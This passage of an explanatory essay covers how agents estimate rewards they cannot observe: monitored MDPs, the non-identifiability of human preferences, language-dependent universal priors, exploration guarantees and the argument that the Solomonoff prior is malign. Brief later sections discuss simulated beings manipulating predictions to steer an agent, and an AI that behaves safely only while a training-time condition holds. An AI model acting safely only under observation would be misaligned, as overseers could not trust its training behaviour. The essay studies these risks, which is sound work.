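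They prove that this last method always works in a finite environment if the agent can get from any state to any other, the monitor never misreports a reward, and every reward is visible under some circumstances. With enough exploration, the agent then sees every reward as often as it needs to. The table treats each state separately, so it can't be used to estimate the reward of a state whose reward never appears. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) replaces the table with learned functions that can generalise to such states, as a later section discusses.

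### Solvable, unsolvable and hopeless

To describe what happens when some rewards never appear, Parisi and colleagues call two monitored processes *indistinguishable* if every policy produces every possible record of visible data with the same probability in both. A process is *solvable* if a single policy is optimal in all the processes that are indistinguishable from it. Otherwise it is *unsolvable*. An unsolvable process is *hopeless* if it is indistinguishable from every other process with the same states, actions, transitions and monitor rewards. This happens, for example, when the monitor returns only blanks.

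Suppose the agent in state 5 of the row can, in each round, take a guaranteed reward of 0.6 or move to state 6, where the reward is either 0 or 1 and the agent never sees it. The best choice depends on the hidden reward, so the problem is unsolvable. If the guaranteed reward is 1 instead, taking it is optimal in both cases, so the problem is solvable even though the agent never learns the reward in state 6. Kazemipour and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which a process is solvable only if the agent can eventually observe every reward.

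For unsolvable processes that aren't hopeless, Parisi and colleagues suggest choosing the policy whose lowest expected return across all the indistinguishable processes is highest. If the alternative to entering state 6 is a certain reward of 0.6, an agent following this worst-case rule stays out. An agent that estimates a 93 percent chance of a 1 there enters every round. Compared with the best choice, the worst-case agent loses 0.4 per round if the reward in state 6 is 1, and the other agent loses 0.6 per round if it is 0. Neither ever sees a reward that would show it was wrong, so the choice between them depends on how much one trusts the prior and how much one fears the worst case.

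### An agent that assumes the worst

Kazemipour and colleagues built an algorithm that learns to follow the worst-case rule. It starts from a standard method that adds a bonus to the estimated value of anything the agent has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks only as the agent gathers data, so an agent with the standard bonus would keep returning forever to a state whose reward it can never observe.

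The algorithm therefore assigns the lowest possible reward to any state and action whose reward the agent has never observed. This creates the opposite problem, since the agent now avoids places where it might have observed a reward with a little more effort. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore set aside some episodes in which the agent ignores its ordinary goal and pursues rewards it has never seen. How strongly it pursues each one depends on an upper limit for the chance of seeing it on the next attempt. After n failures, this limit is 1 − e^(−b/n), where the constant b sets how cautious the agent is about giving up. With b = 5, the limit is 39 percent after 10 failures, 5 percent after 100 and 0.5 percent after 1,000.

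They prove that, with high probability, the agent's policy is within a small amount ε of the best worst-case value on all but a limited number of steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, that number is

(number of states × number of actions × episode length) / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ)

when ρ is small. Here ρ is the lowest chance of seeing a reward, among those the agent has any chance of seeing. For 8 states, 2 actions, episodes of 10 steps, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the formula gives 320 billion steps. Kazemipour and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't suggest practical settings, and they tuned the algorithm by hand for their experiments. They also show, in a simpler setting, that no algorithm can avoid the factor of 1/ρ.

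The guarantee doesn't cover how close the agent comes to the best policy for the true rewards. In one of their examples, the agent can go up to some gold bars, right to a snake, or left to something it will never see, which is either another snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. The agent learns to go up and satisfies the guarantee whether or not the treasure is there.

In tests on 48 benchmark tasks, the algorithm did better than the best earlier method on 43 and about as well on the other 5. A separate task had cells whose rewards were never visible. The new algorithm learned to avoid them, even when the agent saw the other rewards only 5 percent of the time with the monitor on. The earlier method started with random estimates for those cells, had no data to correct them, and kept visiting the cells. The designers had given these cells a true reward of −10, the lowest possible,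 so the new algorithm was right to assume the worst. If the true reward had been high, the agent would have missed it by avoiding the cells.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Rewards can also be impossible to determine in inverse reinforcement learning, where the agent infers them from a person's behaviour. Most methods assume that the person acts optimally apart from random mistakes. Under that assumption, someone who means to get up at seven but switches off the alarm every morning must prefer to stay in bed, because a random mistake would not happen every day.

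In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what happens without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skills, habits and biases. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the person's actual policy π when p(R) = π. To help the person, an agent has to work out R from π alone.

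They also assume that the agent knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. This covers anything the person would say, since speaking is an action. The agent therefore already predicts every action correctly, so more data can't help.

Even so, the agent can't rule out any reward function. For any R, a planner that ignores its input and always returns the person's policy π makes R compatible with that policy. The other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policies are better, and if the person is known to act optimally, watching them in enough different environments can separate reward functions that look alike in one of them. Neither fact narrows down the reward function when the planner is unknown.

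### Four wrong answers that fit perfectly

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that using a simplicity prior to choose among the compatible pairs gives the wrong result, because some absurd pairs are very short. The table applies their constructions to the person with the alarm clock. The first row is the explanation most people would give.

| Reward | Planner | What a helper maximising this reward would do |
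|---|---|---|
| Getting up on time is good | Gives too much weight to comfort in the moment | Help the person get up |
| Everything has a reward of 0 | Ignores the reward and returns π | Anything, since nothing matters |
| 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Keep the person's behaviour exactly as it is |
| −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Get the person to do anything else |
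| Getting up on time is bad | Flips the sign of the reward, then plans as in the first row | Help the person oversleep |

All five pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation. In the last row, the two changes of sign cancel out, so the planner uses the original reward. Changing both signs in any explanation of any person's behaviour produces a compatible pair with the opposite reward.

The complexity argument compares the lengths of these pairs. Given any compatible pair, including the shortest, a short program can run the planner on the reward to obtain π, then wrap π in one of the constructions from the middle three rows. In an ordinary programming language, picking the action with the highest reward takes a short loop. If the conversion adds at most c bits, each of the three *degenerate* pairs in those rows is at most c bits longer than the shortest compatible pair.

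Suppose the shortest pair takes 1,000 bits to describe and c is 20, so each degenerate pair takes at most 1,020 bits. If the sensible explanation takes 1,200 bits, each degenerate pair has at least 2¹⁸⁰ times its weight, and nothing the person does can change that ratio.

Flipping both signs also adds at most c bits to the description, so the pair in the last row is about as long as the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that complexity fails to distinguish a reward function from its negative. Strictly, the theorem only limits the difference to c bits, and in the row of eight a difference of 4 bits gave A 16 times the weight of B. A simplicity prior could therefore clearly favour the true reward over its negative, or as easily do the reverse, depending on small details of the language. The person's behaviour would not show which of the two rewards was the true one.

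Penalising slow programs doesn't remove the problem. The planner that ignores its input takes about as long to run as the policy, so a speed prior doesn't rule it out. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone doesn't work either, because a reward of 0 everywhere is as simple as possible. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone still allows a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

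### Is the sensible explanation really longer?

The argument needs the sensible pair to be well above the minimum length, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. Their evidence is informal. A sensible pair has to specify the size of each bias in every situation. In one experiment on *anchoring*, for example, the digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also argue that knowing π isn't enough to reconstruct a sensible pair, because judgements about what counts as rational vary between cultures and individuals, and one person's answers can change with the order of the questions. Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule that separates goals from mistakes.

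Critics reply that the shortest description of the behaviour may already contain the sensible pair. If a person's brain combines a set of goals with a way of planning, the shortest description of their behaviour could be one that writes down both and applies the planning method to the goals. A degenerate pair would have to include that whole description plus the extra code to present it as a planner and a reward, so it would be slightly longer than the sensible pair.

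They add that the original argument seems to prove too much. Simplicity seems to serve physicists well, even though one could also construct degenerate versions of their division between laws and initial conditions, such as a "law" that lists everything that ever happens.

The usual answer is that the universe may well run on compact laws, but it would be surprising if a brain contained a single reward function that it tries to maximise. If it doesn't, the shortest description of a person's behaviour need not mention planners or rewards at all. The theorem doesn't settle this dispute, which depends on how brains work. But even if the critics are right about the three degenerate pairs, the pair with the opposite reward is still within c bits of the sensible one.

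### What a wrong answer costs

If an agent knows nothing about the reward function, then whatever policy it follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann cite this bound, which Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for corrupted reward signals.

The simplest case is a helper that must choose between two options, each with a reward between −1 and 1. A helper that always picks the same option risks the largest possible regret, 2, which occurs when that option has a reward of −1 and the other has a reward of 1. Flipping a fair coin keeps its expected regret to at most 1, and no other strategy guarantees less.

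A simplicity prior would make the helper more decisive but give it no new information. The harm depends on which pair the prior favours. A helper that settles on the third row of the table is merely useless, since it preserves every mistake the person makes. A helper that settles on the last row works against the person, and the person's objections would not change its conclusion, because the pair in that row predicts those objections too.

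### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is impossible. People often judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as well as machines, people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation alone. These *normative assumptions*, as Armstrong and Mindermann call them, concern which rewards a person is likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The hope is that a few would be enough for an agent to infer the rest from data.

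One possible source is the way a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls rather than folding. Perhaps she wants the money and expects from her cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he will. Her choice fits both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites in this situation.

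The two versions of Alice would run different algorithms. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Someone who could read the algorithm could tell which reward she has, even though her call doesn't reveal it, but only if they knew which quantity in her head stands for her chance of winning. A variable's name might suggest this in a program, but a brain has no such labels, so a helper would need a further assumption about what the quantities mean.

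## Does the choice of description language decide the estimate?

The choice of description language can determine an agent's reward estimate for a state it has not visited, and therefore whether it ever goes there. For states the agent does visit, the language affects only how many mistakes it makes before it learns the pattern.

### The invariance theorem

A universal machine U can run programs written for another universal machine V if an interpreter for V comes first. If that interpreter is c bits long, no object's complexity on U exceeds its complexity on V by more than c bits. The same argument works in the other direction, with an interpreter for U. Taking c as the longer of the two lengths gives the *invariance theorem*:

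|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every object x

The constant depends on the machines but not on x.

The theorem limits the number of wrong predictions along the path an agent takes. In the endless row of states, an agent whose language describes the true rule in 20 bits guesses wrong at most 20 times. If c is 100, any other agent's language describes the rule in at most 120 bits, so that agent guesses wrong at most 120 times. The extra 100 mistakes hardly matter over a million states, but with only eight states, an agent could guess wrong in all of them without exceeding either limit.

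Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, warns that the invariance theorem's guarantee of agreement "up to a constant" is weaker than it sounds. For any two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per symbol goes to zero as the sequence grows, but for a fixed sequence, we can make the difference as large as we like by our choice of machines. An agent that has seen five rewards and must estimate the reward in state 6 has a short, fixed sequence, so the theorem does little to limit how much its estimate depends on the choice of machine.

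### Exchanging the lengths of A and B

In the row of eight states, hypothesis A (the rewards alternate to the end) took 6 bits, and hypothesis B (they alternate up to state 5 and are 0 after that) took 10. Suppose another language has a short word for B's pattern and has to describe A as an exception to it, so B takes 6 bits and A takes 10. The other lengths stay the same.

| Hypothesis | Weight in the original language | Weight in the swapped language | Reward in state 6 |
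|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 in even states | 256 | 16 | 1 |
| B: as A up to state 5, then 0 | 16 | 256 | 0 |
| C: as A up to state 5, then 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| The 8 lists that fit | 8 in total | 8 in total | 1 in four lists |

The probability of a reward of 1 in state 6 falls from 268/288, or 93 percent, to 28/288, or 10 percent, even though the agent has seen the same five rewards in both cases. The description lengths of A and B each changed by only 4 bits, but in opposite directions, so the odds between A and B changed by a factor of 2⁸ = 256.

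One visit to state 6 would remove most of the disagreement. If its reward is 1, agents with either language reject B. The estimated probability of a 1 in state 8 rises from 93 to 99 percent with one language and from 10 to 93 percent with the other.

But the language also affects whether the agent makes that visit. In the earlier choice between a certain reward of 0.6 and visiting state 6, with a discount factor of 0.9, the visit was worthwhile only if the estimate was above about 13 percent. The agent with the original language visits state 6 in the first round, while the agent with the swapped language never does, so its estimate stays at 10 percent.

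### Dogmatic priors

A more patient agent with the swapped language would visit state 6, because at a discount factor above about 0.93 the possible gain outweighs one lost round. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct universal priors under which no amount of patience makes the agent explore.

They start from any policy that a program can compute, such as "always take the certain reward", and an ordinary universal mixture ξ. They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first deviation, ν gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. The new prior mixes the two:

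ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Here ε is a small number, say 0.01. Since ξ contains every computable environment, each of them still has some weight in ξ′, so ξ′ is also a universal mixture. After rescaling, ν has weight 1/(1 + ε), or about 99 percent, and ξ has the remaining 1 percent.

While the agent follows the policy, ν and ξ assign the same probability to every observation, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights at 99 and 1 percent, however long the agent continues. If it deviates, it expects zero reward under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), or just under 0.01. Following the policy is worth about 0.6. The agent therefore never deviates and never learns that ν's prediction of zero reward is false. A guaranteed reward of 0.02 per round would be enough to keep it following the policy.

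A *dogmatic prior* can make an agent do worse than chance. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a policy that gets every third bit right earns an average of 1/3. AIXI with a prior dogmatic about this policy also earns 1/3, while random guessing earns 1/2.

Requiring short interpreters does not obviously exclude such languages. With ε = 0.01, programs for the ordinary machine need at most 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. In the other direction, the interpreter has to include the policy and ε, but a policy like "do nothing" is short. Measuring interpreter length also requires a reference machine, which raises the same question of which machine to choose. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to avoid a reference machine by weighting all machines according to how easily they simulate one another. It failed because no stable set of weights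 exists.

Leike and Hutter's *indifference prior* leaves the agent with no preference between actions if it cares only about its first m steps. Every program for the machine that defines this prior begins with m arbitrary bits, one for each step. With two possible actions, a 1 makes the machine swap them on that step, and a 0 leaves them unchanged. Both values are equally likely, so each action has the same predicted consequences, and every policy is optimal under this prior.

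### What remains of AIXI's optimality

Legg and Hutter measure an agent's intelligence by its value averaged over all computable environments, with universal weights. AIXI maximizes this same quantity under its own prior, so it gets the highest score if the measure and the agent use the same universal Turing machine. Leike and Hutter prove that if the machines differ, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. For any computable policy, including "do nothing", some universal mixture gives that policy a score arbitrarily close to the highest possible.

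Leike and Hutter show that every policy is *Pareto optimal*, which was another claim made for AIXI. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. For any policy and any rival, some computable environment leads both to a point where they choose differently, then gives the policy a reward of 1 forever and the rival 0 forever. The rival therefore does worse in at least one environment. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine.

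Leike also presents a result by Laurent Orseau that holds for every language, not just the dogmatic ones, whose machines Leike and Hutter themselves call unnatural. Suppose an agent can collect a reward of 1/2 on every step or take a detour that gives no reward and gets longer each time. If the true environment has a prior weight of w, the agent always expects to be able to get at least w/2, because the true environment offers 1/2. It also learns that late detours are worth almost nothing, so at some point, which depends on the language, it stops taking them for good. If the environment is instead one that is identical up to that point but where the detour then leads to a reward of 1 on every step, the agent never finds out, and its value stays 1/2 below the best possible. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

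### Exploration as a cure

To overcome its prior, an agent has to explore more than seems optimal under its own estimates. One method is *Thompson sampling*, the strategy described earlier of following the best policy for a randomly drawn hypothesis. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016), the agent keeps each hypothesis until only a small share of the total discounted weight of future rewards remains, then draws again. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a share of 1 percent, that takes 44 steps.

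Leike et al. prove that under Thompson sampling, the expected gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value goes to zero in every environment with positive prior weight. Leike's informal explanation is that if the agent draws a hypothesis that predicts too much reward, it receives less than predicted, and the hypothesis loses weight. A hypothesis that predicts too little may keep its weight if the agent follows the policy it recommends, as "state 6 gives reward 0" does when the agent stays away from state 6. But the true environment also keeps some weight, so the agent sometimes draws it or a similar one, and then finds rewards that the pessimistic hypothesis ruled out.

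In the swapped language, each draw has a 28/288 chance of producing a hypothesis in which state 6 has a reward of 1. The agent therefore visits state 6 after about ten draws on average, and the chance that it still hasn't done so after 50 is 0.6 percent. In the original language, it would most likely visit after the first draw. The choice of language now affects only how long the agent takes to get there. Under the dogmatic prior, about one draw in 101 comes from ξ, and a single deviation that doesn't lead to hell refutes ν.

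The theorem gives no rate, and Leike and colleagues think concrete rates are probably impossible for such a large class of environments. The agent also can't finish exploring, because a path that was closed on the first thousand visits may be open on the next. It has to keep checking, each time for long enough to see what lies at the end.

### The price of trying everything

An agent that has to keep checking everything will also try actions it cannot recover from. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that an agent whose value converges to the best achievable in every environment must "try everything" infinitely often. Every conceivable event then eventually happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent, so the agent eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to. They call an agent that has lost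 this ability incapacitated, though they admit that the word doesn't suit a chess program that could never destroy itself.

The proof assumes that the agent isn't offered near-maximal rewards forever, since an agent that recognised such an offer could stop exploring. The conclusion holds without this assumption for all asymptotically optimal agents known at the time.

Asymptotic optimality does not penalise an agent for this because it compares the agent only with the best it can still achieve, as the bounds for optimistic agents do. Leike and Hutter make this objection to another agent, BayesExp, which adds bursts of exploration to a Bayesian agent. BayesExp has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

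A dogmatic prior may also be right that deviating from the policy leads to hell. If ν is the true environment, an agent with this prior keeps receiving 0.6 per round, while a Thompson sampling agent eventually draws a hypothesis that recommends deviating and then receives 0 forever. No observation made while following the policy can distinguish this case from one where deviating does not lead to hell.

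### Does the universal prior justify Occam's razor?

If the language can matter this much, it is unclear why a short description should be evidence of truth. A common argument for favouring simple hypotheses holds in both the original and the swapped language, so it doesn't favour A over B. The argument appears in *New Philosophical Work on Solomonoff Induction*, an online discussion of Sterkenburg's work. There are infinitely many hypotheses and their probabilities add up to 1, so these must tend to zero as complexity grows. Any simple hypothesis with positive probability is therefore more probable than all but finitely many complex ones. As one commenter notes, this concerns only the limit.

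Sterkenburg argues that the universal prior doesn't justify Occam's razor. Every prior corresponds to some code in which more probable hypotheses have shorter descriptions, so a hypothesis is simple only relative to a code, just as it is probable only relative to a prior.

The connection with short programs is also less essential than the usual definition suggests. Sterkenburg proved that the fair coin flips behind the usual weights can be replaced with another computable source of random bits, such as a biased coin, without changing the class of universal mixtures. With a biased coin, a program's weight depends on which bits it contains as well as on its length.

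The mixture is reliable because it dominates every computable environment, the only property that the bound on prediction errors requires. Sterkenburg therefore concludes that Solomonoff induction rests on an assumption about the world, roughly that a computable process generates the data. He called this the assumption of effectiveness in an earlier paper, *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*.

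Defenders often describe the universal mixture as a gold standard that practical methods should approximate. Sterkenburg replies that every computable method already approximates it for some universal machine, because one can design the machine so that a search with limited time finds only that method. The advice to approximate the mixture then amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible. Sterkenburg also cites a dilemma posed by Sven Neth. Defenders answer the worry about the choice of machine by saying that different universal mixtures eventually agree, and the worry about computability by pointing to computable approximations. But two such approximations need not eventually agree, so the first answer doesn't cover the approximations that the second relies on.

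The critique is strongest for unvisited states. Along the visited path, dominance ensures that the data eventually outweigh the prior, whichever description language the prior came from. For an unvisited state such as state 6, dominance only keeps the estimate from being exactly 0 or 1 while hypotheses on both sides remain.

### Measuring length from what the learner already knows

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity has no absolute meaning, so they measure how accessible a hypothesis is from the learner's *information vantage point*, which includes all the information the learner already has. Formally, they give the universal machine a second input q, which contains this information and which programs can read. For example, the text of *Hamlet* is long to write out, but a short command is enough if the learner can download it. Any language the learner knows is also in q, so using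 it takes only the bits needed to point to it.

Suppose the agent with the swapped language has records of 100 earlier rows, all of which alternated to the end. It can then describe A in 3 bits as "like the earlier rows". This raises A's weight from 16 to 2,048 and the probability of a reward of 1 in state 6 from 10 to 89 percent, so the background information outweighs the language's bias toward B.

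The estimate also depends on how the agent uses the records. If it treats them as background for a new problem, it must assign some probability to the new row being different, however many records it has. If it treats all the rows as one long sequence, the probability that a universal mixture assigns to the new row also alternating approaches 1 as the number of alternating rows grows.

Ebtekar and colleagues support their proposal with a bound on regret, measured here in prediction loss, log₂(1/p), rather than reward. For any data x and any rival predictor,

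loss of the universal predictor − loss of the rival ≤ I(rival : x) + constant

The term I(rival : x) is the number of bits of loss the universal predictor would save on x if it were also given the rival's code. A rival can therefore achieve a much lower loss than the universal predictor only if its code contains information about x that q lacks. A long string of unrelated random bits in the code gives the rival no advantage. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a short program, even a randomised one, can't be expected to produce much information about x that isn't already in q. A designer who starts from q therefore has no reliable way to build a much better predictor.

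The bound answers part of Sterkenburg's critique because it does not assume that a computable process generates the data. It justifies the universal predictor by comparison with the alternatives available to the learner, without assuming that the world is simple.

### Does the answer reach states the agent never visits?

The bound covers only the sequence x that the learner observes. If the agent never enters state 6, the reward there is not part of x, and a rival that predicts it correctly gains no advantage. Estimates of 93 percent and 10 percent therefore both satisfy the bound.

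Even a visit to state 6 would make little difference to the bound. If the reward there is 1, the agent that gave this a probability of 10 percent loses about 3.2 bits more than the one that gave it 93 percent, and a constant of a few bits covers that gap. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend choosing a reference machine that keeps the constants small, but even a small constant matters when the decision depends on one state.

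Access to several languages doesn't settle the estimate either. If the agent knows both the original and the swapped language and gives each half the weight, A and B each have a weight of 136, and the probability of a reward of 1 in state 6 is 148/288, or 51 percent. With no further information in q, the agent's estimate is close to the uniform prior's estimate of one half.

Dogmatic priors show the same gap between prediction and action. While the agent follows the favoured policy, the dogmatic mixture makes the same predictions as the ordinary one, so no bound on prediction loss along that path can separate them. Yet only an agent using the ordinary mixture would ever explore.

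Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem applies only to this logarithmic loss, which lets a predictor hedge by giving intermediate probabilities. It fails for predictors that must output 0 or 1, because of a diagonal argument explained in the next section. An agent deciding whether to enter state 6 also has to make a binary choice.

They also describe an AI version of Goodman's puzzle. Suppose some condition holds throughout an AI system's training but ends when people start using it. Define "saferous" as safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. Every training example of safe behaviour is then also an example of saferous behaviour, just as the first five rewards in the row fit both A and B. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest asking what the universal predictor would infer from the same information. If it would also infer "saferous" instead of "safe", a better learning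 algorithm won't help, and the designers have to supply the missing information.

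## Where does the method fail for complex or adversarial rewards?

A simplicity prior helps with an unvisited state only if a short description covers both the reward there and the rewards the agent has already observed. If the remaining rewards follow no pattern, the agent has to visit each remaining state to learn its reward. The prior can also mislead the agent if the true rewards break a simple rule in unvisited states, if someone chooses the rewards to contradict the prior's predictions, or if the reward signal doesn't measure what the designer wanted.

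### Rewards without a pattern

Suppose a coin flip sets the reward in each of 1,000 unvisited states. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of rewards, but by Kraft's inequality at most 2⁹⁹⁰ of them can have descriptions of 990 bits or fewer. So at most one list in 1,024 has a description at least 10 bits shorter than the list itself.

A predictor that did much better than chance on such a list could be used to shorten the list's description. Suppose it guesses 600 of the 1,000 rewards correctly. One could then recover the whole list from the predictor, the number of wrong guesses (about 10 bits) and a record of which guesses were wrong (about 966 bits). If the list has no description shorter than 1,000 bits, the predictor must take at least 24 bits, ignoring a small constant. To get 700 right, it would need about 114 bits. If the rewards already seen don't help to shorten the list, the information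 in those bits must come from some other source.

The prior does little harm when the observed rewards contradict every short hypothesis. In the row of eight, only lists would then remain, and the estimate for each unvisited state would be one half, which gives the agent no help in deciding where to go.

Rewards can have a very long description and still be easy to predict. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, gives the example of a long random string followed by zeros forever. A predictor that always guesses 0 eventually stops making mistakes, however long the string is. The difficulty of predicting rewards in unvisited states depends on how many bits those rewards add to a description of the rewards in visited states.

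### Exceptions that take ten bits

Suppose a simple rule gives every state a reward of 1, and a second hypothesis adds an exception for one unvisited state, which makes its description 10 bits longer. A simplicity prior gives the second hypothesis 1/1,024 of the weight of the first. Both predict the same rewards in all other states, so even a million visits to those states would leave that ratio unchanged.

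Whether such a small probability matters depends on what the agent could lose. Suppose it normally takes a certain reward of 0.6 each round, but can enter the new state once instead. If the rule holds, it gets 1 and gains 0.4. If the exception holds, the state is a trap, and the agent gets 0 in that round and every later one. With a discount factor of γ, it then loses 0.6/(1 − γ). Entering is worthwhile if

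1,024 × 0.4 > 0.6/(1 − γ)

which is true for γ below about 0.9985. At γ = 0.99 the possible loss is 60, and the agent enters. At γ = 0.999 the possible loss is 600, and it stays out. In general, an exception of c bits decides the action once the possible loss is more than 2ᶜ times the possible gain.

The agent can go wrong whether or not the trap exists. If the trap is real and γ is 0.99, the agent enters it. The bound on wrong guesses still holds, because this is only one mistake, however much reward the agent loses. If there is no trap and γ is 0.999, the agent never enters the state and never learns that it is safe. Ten bits can specify any one of about a thousand states, so the same reasoning could keep the agent out of all of them.

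Unbounded rewards would make this worse. A loss of 10¹⁰⁰ can be described in far fewer than the 332 bits needed to bring its weight down to about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The agent's choices would then depend on whichever remote possibility had the largest reward or loss. Most of the theorems above avoid this by assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

### Rewards that contradict the predictor

Some rewards have a short description and still make a particular predictor wrong about every state. For example, a program might move along an endless row of states and predict from the rewards so far whether the next one is 0 or 1. Any such program will be wrong about every state if each reward is set to the opposite of what it has just predicted.

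For example, if a predictor predicts 0 first and then repeats the last reward, the row of rewards is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. If it instead predicts a change each time after the first 0, the row is 1 everywhere. Each predictor fails on a pattern that the other would predict correctly from the second state on.

A program for the contradicting row needs only the predictor and some fixed instructions to run it and reverse its answer. If the instructions take c bits, then

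K(contradicting rewards) ≤ K(predictor) + c

The proofs by Suwandi and by Filan and colleagues in an earlier section used the same construction against predictors that give probabilities.

Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme for a formal inductive logic. Sterkenburg presents it as a conflict between two requirements. A universal method should eventually detect every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable. But every computable method has a contradicting row, a computable pattern that the method never detects.

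The universal mixture can detect every computable pattern only because it isn't computable. Approximating it doesn't avoid the problem, because someone must decide when to stop improving the approximation and make a prediction. If a program decides, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, so there is a row of rewards that contradicts its predictions too.

Legg uses the construction to show that powerful predictors must be complex. The theorem counts a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes about it. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of about n or more. Otherwise, the sequence built to contradict it would have a complexity of at most n, and the predictor would fail to learn it. If c is 50, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 1,000 bits must have a complexity of more than 950 bits.

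Predictors only slightly longer than n exist. Legg's example contains a count of the programs of up to n bits that produce output forever, and this count takes about n bits to write down. But for large enough n, no fixed system of mathematical axioms can prove that any particular predictor is this powerful. Legg puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and machine. These results also apply to reinforcement learning, because an agent has to predict its rewards.

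Rewards that only complex predictors can learn are extremely slow to compute. Legg proves that one fixed, short predictor eventually learns any sequence whose nth entry some program can produce in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, which is more computation than any real agent could do. In practice, the risk of failure is therefore probably greatest when someone else can run the agent's program and set rewards that contradict its predictions.

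Suppose an opponent that knows the agent's program hides a reward of 1 behind one of two doors each round, choosing the door it predicts the agent won't pick. If the program is deterministic, the agent always gets 0. If the program chooses by coin flips that the opponent can't predict, the agent averages one half per round.

### Hypotheses that predict well until it matters

The universal mixture includes programs that simulate entire universes. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that the inhabitants of such universes could manipulate the mixture's predictions for their own ends, which would make the universal prior *malign*.

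The argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) starts with a short program that describes a universe with simple laws, such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few rules. Given enough time, such a universe may produce beings who pursue goals and control more and more of it. To make predictions, the program also needs an output channel, such as one cell that it reads at regular intervals. Beings who discover that their universe has simple laws could infer that programs simulating it have considerable weight in the mixture. They could then take control of the cells that a short program is likely to read.

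They would also have to decide whose predictions to influence. *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* discusses an account in which they consider many civilisations and find the sequences that those civilisations predict using Solomonoff induction. They then favour the sequences for which their own universe has a high prior probability and a false prediction would benefit them most.

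In the row of eight, such a program would correctly output 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 for the first five states and give a false reward only when the agent faced a decision the beings cared about. This resembles an exception clause, but it needs no extra bits to specify the important decision because the beings identify it inside the simulation. One visit to state 6 would refute the program if the beings had falsely promised a reward there, but if they falsely warn the agent away, it never visits the state and so never finds the error.

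The argument depends on how long these programs are compared with honest ones, which nobody has calculated. An honest program has to describe our universe and locate the agent's observations in it. If that takes 300 bits and a manipulated program takes 290, the manipulated program has 1,024 times the weight. If the lengths are reversed, the manipulated program has little influence.

Critics reply that if a sequence is important for many decisions, there should be a simple reason why. An honest program could use that reason to find the sequence, without simulating anyone who deliberates about it. Defenders answer that an honest program would have to encode the reason in very few bits, whereas the simulated beings can search for the most efficient method. The beings also have to work out what the mixture will predict, and the mixture contains simulations of them. They could only approximate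 its predictions, and the errors might build up.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) takes the argument more seriously than before. Solomonoff induction doesn't model itself as running on a computer inside the world it predicts, although any real predictor would be. Wyeth thinks this mistake may make it vulnerable to manipulation, but still has many reservations about the argument. A commenter on the post expects the argument to fail when someone tries to formalise it, and points out that any robot would use an approximation of Solomonoff induction, to which the argument may not apply.

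*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* doubts that a speed prior would solve the problem. Simulating a universe takes a long time, but a program could reason about such beings in the abstract without simulating their universe. For instance, a program that estimates how likely it is that aliens keep the Earth as a zoo can be both short and fast. Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, considers Solomonoff induction inessential to the argument. If so, changing the prior may not be enough. The argument doesn't apply directly to the restricted languages of the earlier examples, such as prediction suffix trees of limited depth, because they can't describe a universe with inhabitants.

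### A reward signal that is wrong

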